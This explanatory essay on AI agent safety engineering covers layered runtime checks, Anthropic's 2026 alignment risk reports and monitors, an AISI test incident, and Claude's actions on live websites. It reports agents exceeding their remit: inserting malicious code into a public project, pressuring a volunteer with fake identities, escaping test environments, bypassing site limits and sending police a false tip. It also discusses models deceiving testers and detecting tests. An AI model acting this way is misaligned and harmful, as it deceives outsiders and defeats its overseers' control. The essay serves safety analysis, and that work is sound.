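An agent can cause harm between releases, so some checks have to run while it works. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single filter can perform these checks, because the information it needs becomes available at different times. They propose three layers, each with an assume-guarantee contract like those in ScenicProver.

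The example is a robot in a care home that visits residents and brings them water. Each layer assumes that the guarantees of the layer before it hold. Before the robot moves, the user layer checks the plan against its instructions and the home's rules, such as not disturbing people who are resting. The operational layer then checks the surroundings and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. During the visit, the functional layer limits the force of the robot's arm and stops it if someone steps into its path.

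If the three guarantees hold with probabilities of at least 99%, 98% and 97%, all of them hold together with a probability of at least:

*0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 − 2 = 0.94*

Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula, meant to be more precise, that adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. As printed, it can overstate safety. Suppose all three layers fail on the same 2% of tasks and work on all the others. The system is safe on 98% of tasks, but the formula gives 3 × 0.98 − 2 + 3 × 0.02 = 1, or 100%. Subtracting the probability that all three layers fail at once corrects the error. This could matter in practice because the same language model may run several layers, and a fault in it could disable them all.

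When a supplier replaces the model, the contracts stay the same, but the engineers have to estimate the probabilities again. Even 300 independent runs without a failure would support a probability of only about 99% for one layer. Agent runs provide less information than this suggests because each step depends on earlier steps. Bensalem and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with agents that mislead one another.

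### What Anthropic published in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic was publishing documents that serve much of the same purpose as a safety case. Their forerunner, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was released in October 2025. It concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with an internal review and an independent review by the evaluation organisation METR.

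Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) describes specific ways in which the model Claude Mythos Preview could cause harm. Anthropic's two central claims are that the model does not have dangerous, coherent goals that would increase these risks, and that it is not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. The second claim answers an undercutting defeater, because a model that deceived its testers could make all the other evidence worthless. Anthropic also disclosed that the model had shown some willingness to take misaligned actions to complete its work.

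Three days later, Anthropic corrected the document, narrowing its claims to what the evidence could support. It clarified that the testers who tried to defeat the monitoring system had attacked one key component, not the whole system, and that parts of the document covered only risks from failures like those already found in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks.

New models and incidents can also trigger a revision. The summer's incidents involved other models, so they did not directly refute the April claims, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks. But its pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe. Anthropic already knew of milder examples, and it writes that the incidents changed its view of how serious the consequences could be. In hazard analysis terms, it had identified the hazard but underestimated its severity.

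Anthropic then added to its tests an exercise that could not be solved within the rules, to find out whether a model would break them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company also installed a runtime monitor. If a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It therefore checks the assumption that had failed, which was that the exercises had no internet connection.

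Anthropic also had to revise its search for incidents. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and led Anthropic to disclose three incidents, but it missed some exercises that had internet access. One of these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It is now setting up a regular process for such disclosures, with criteria for what it reports and when.

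### The July test that reached a real software project

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 that shows what can happen when a risk judgement made for earlier models is applied to newer ones. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. It allowed internet access and had the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off to measure what the models could do. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

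Several assumptions failed at once:

| Assumption | What happened | What AISI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents will use the internet only to download tools. | An agent used it to approach real people. | Staff must justify internet access for each evaluation, and detailed network controls limit it. |
| A model with alignment training does not need to be told to leave outsiders alone. | Agents tried to deceive people without any instruction to do so. | Evaluations must assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, and limit the effects in advance. |
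| General security monitoring is sufficient. | It raised the alarm only after the agent had acted. | New monitoring can flag or block actions during a run. |
| The agent can solve the task by permitted means. | In some runs, a faulty prompt made this appear impossible. | Staff check that each task has a permitted solution. |

The faulty prompts do not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed. The assumption about internet access had the greatest effect. AISI had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Such a change is easy to overlook because the evaluation can stay the same while the models inside it become more capable.

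STPA would direct attention to the command to stop a run. The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July. The team ended every run within an hour of the alarm on the 28th, so the command worked well, but it came late because the team had no feedback designed to show what the agents were doing. An analysis restricted to catastrophes, or to losses to the organisation running the test, might have left out the volunteer.

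Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The overall rate of 8% does not show these differences. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would act this way if each run started afresh.

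### Claude's actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a different group of incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026). In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember someone who matched a description.

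A test on live websites is harmless only if the model's actions affect no one outside the test. The assumption that they wouldn't proved false when the police received the tip. Claude also got round a website's restrictions, which had been assumed to keep the model out.

Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern. This removes the hazard from those evaluations, and safety engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to reducing its risk. The change does not cover internal use, where employees may need Claude to work with real websites. For that use, the company could let Claude read pages but require a person's approval before it submits a form. This rule would have stopped the police tip, but not necessarily the cases in which Claude bypassed a restriction to read public data.

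Monitoring could catch some of the remaining cases, although the evidence it provides is getting weaker as models advance. For evaluations, developers can replace live websites with copies, so that a false tip reaches nobody. But if a copy differs noticeably from the real site, the model can more easily detect the test, and its good behaviour is then weaker evidence of how it will behave on the real site.
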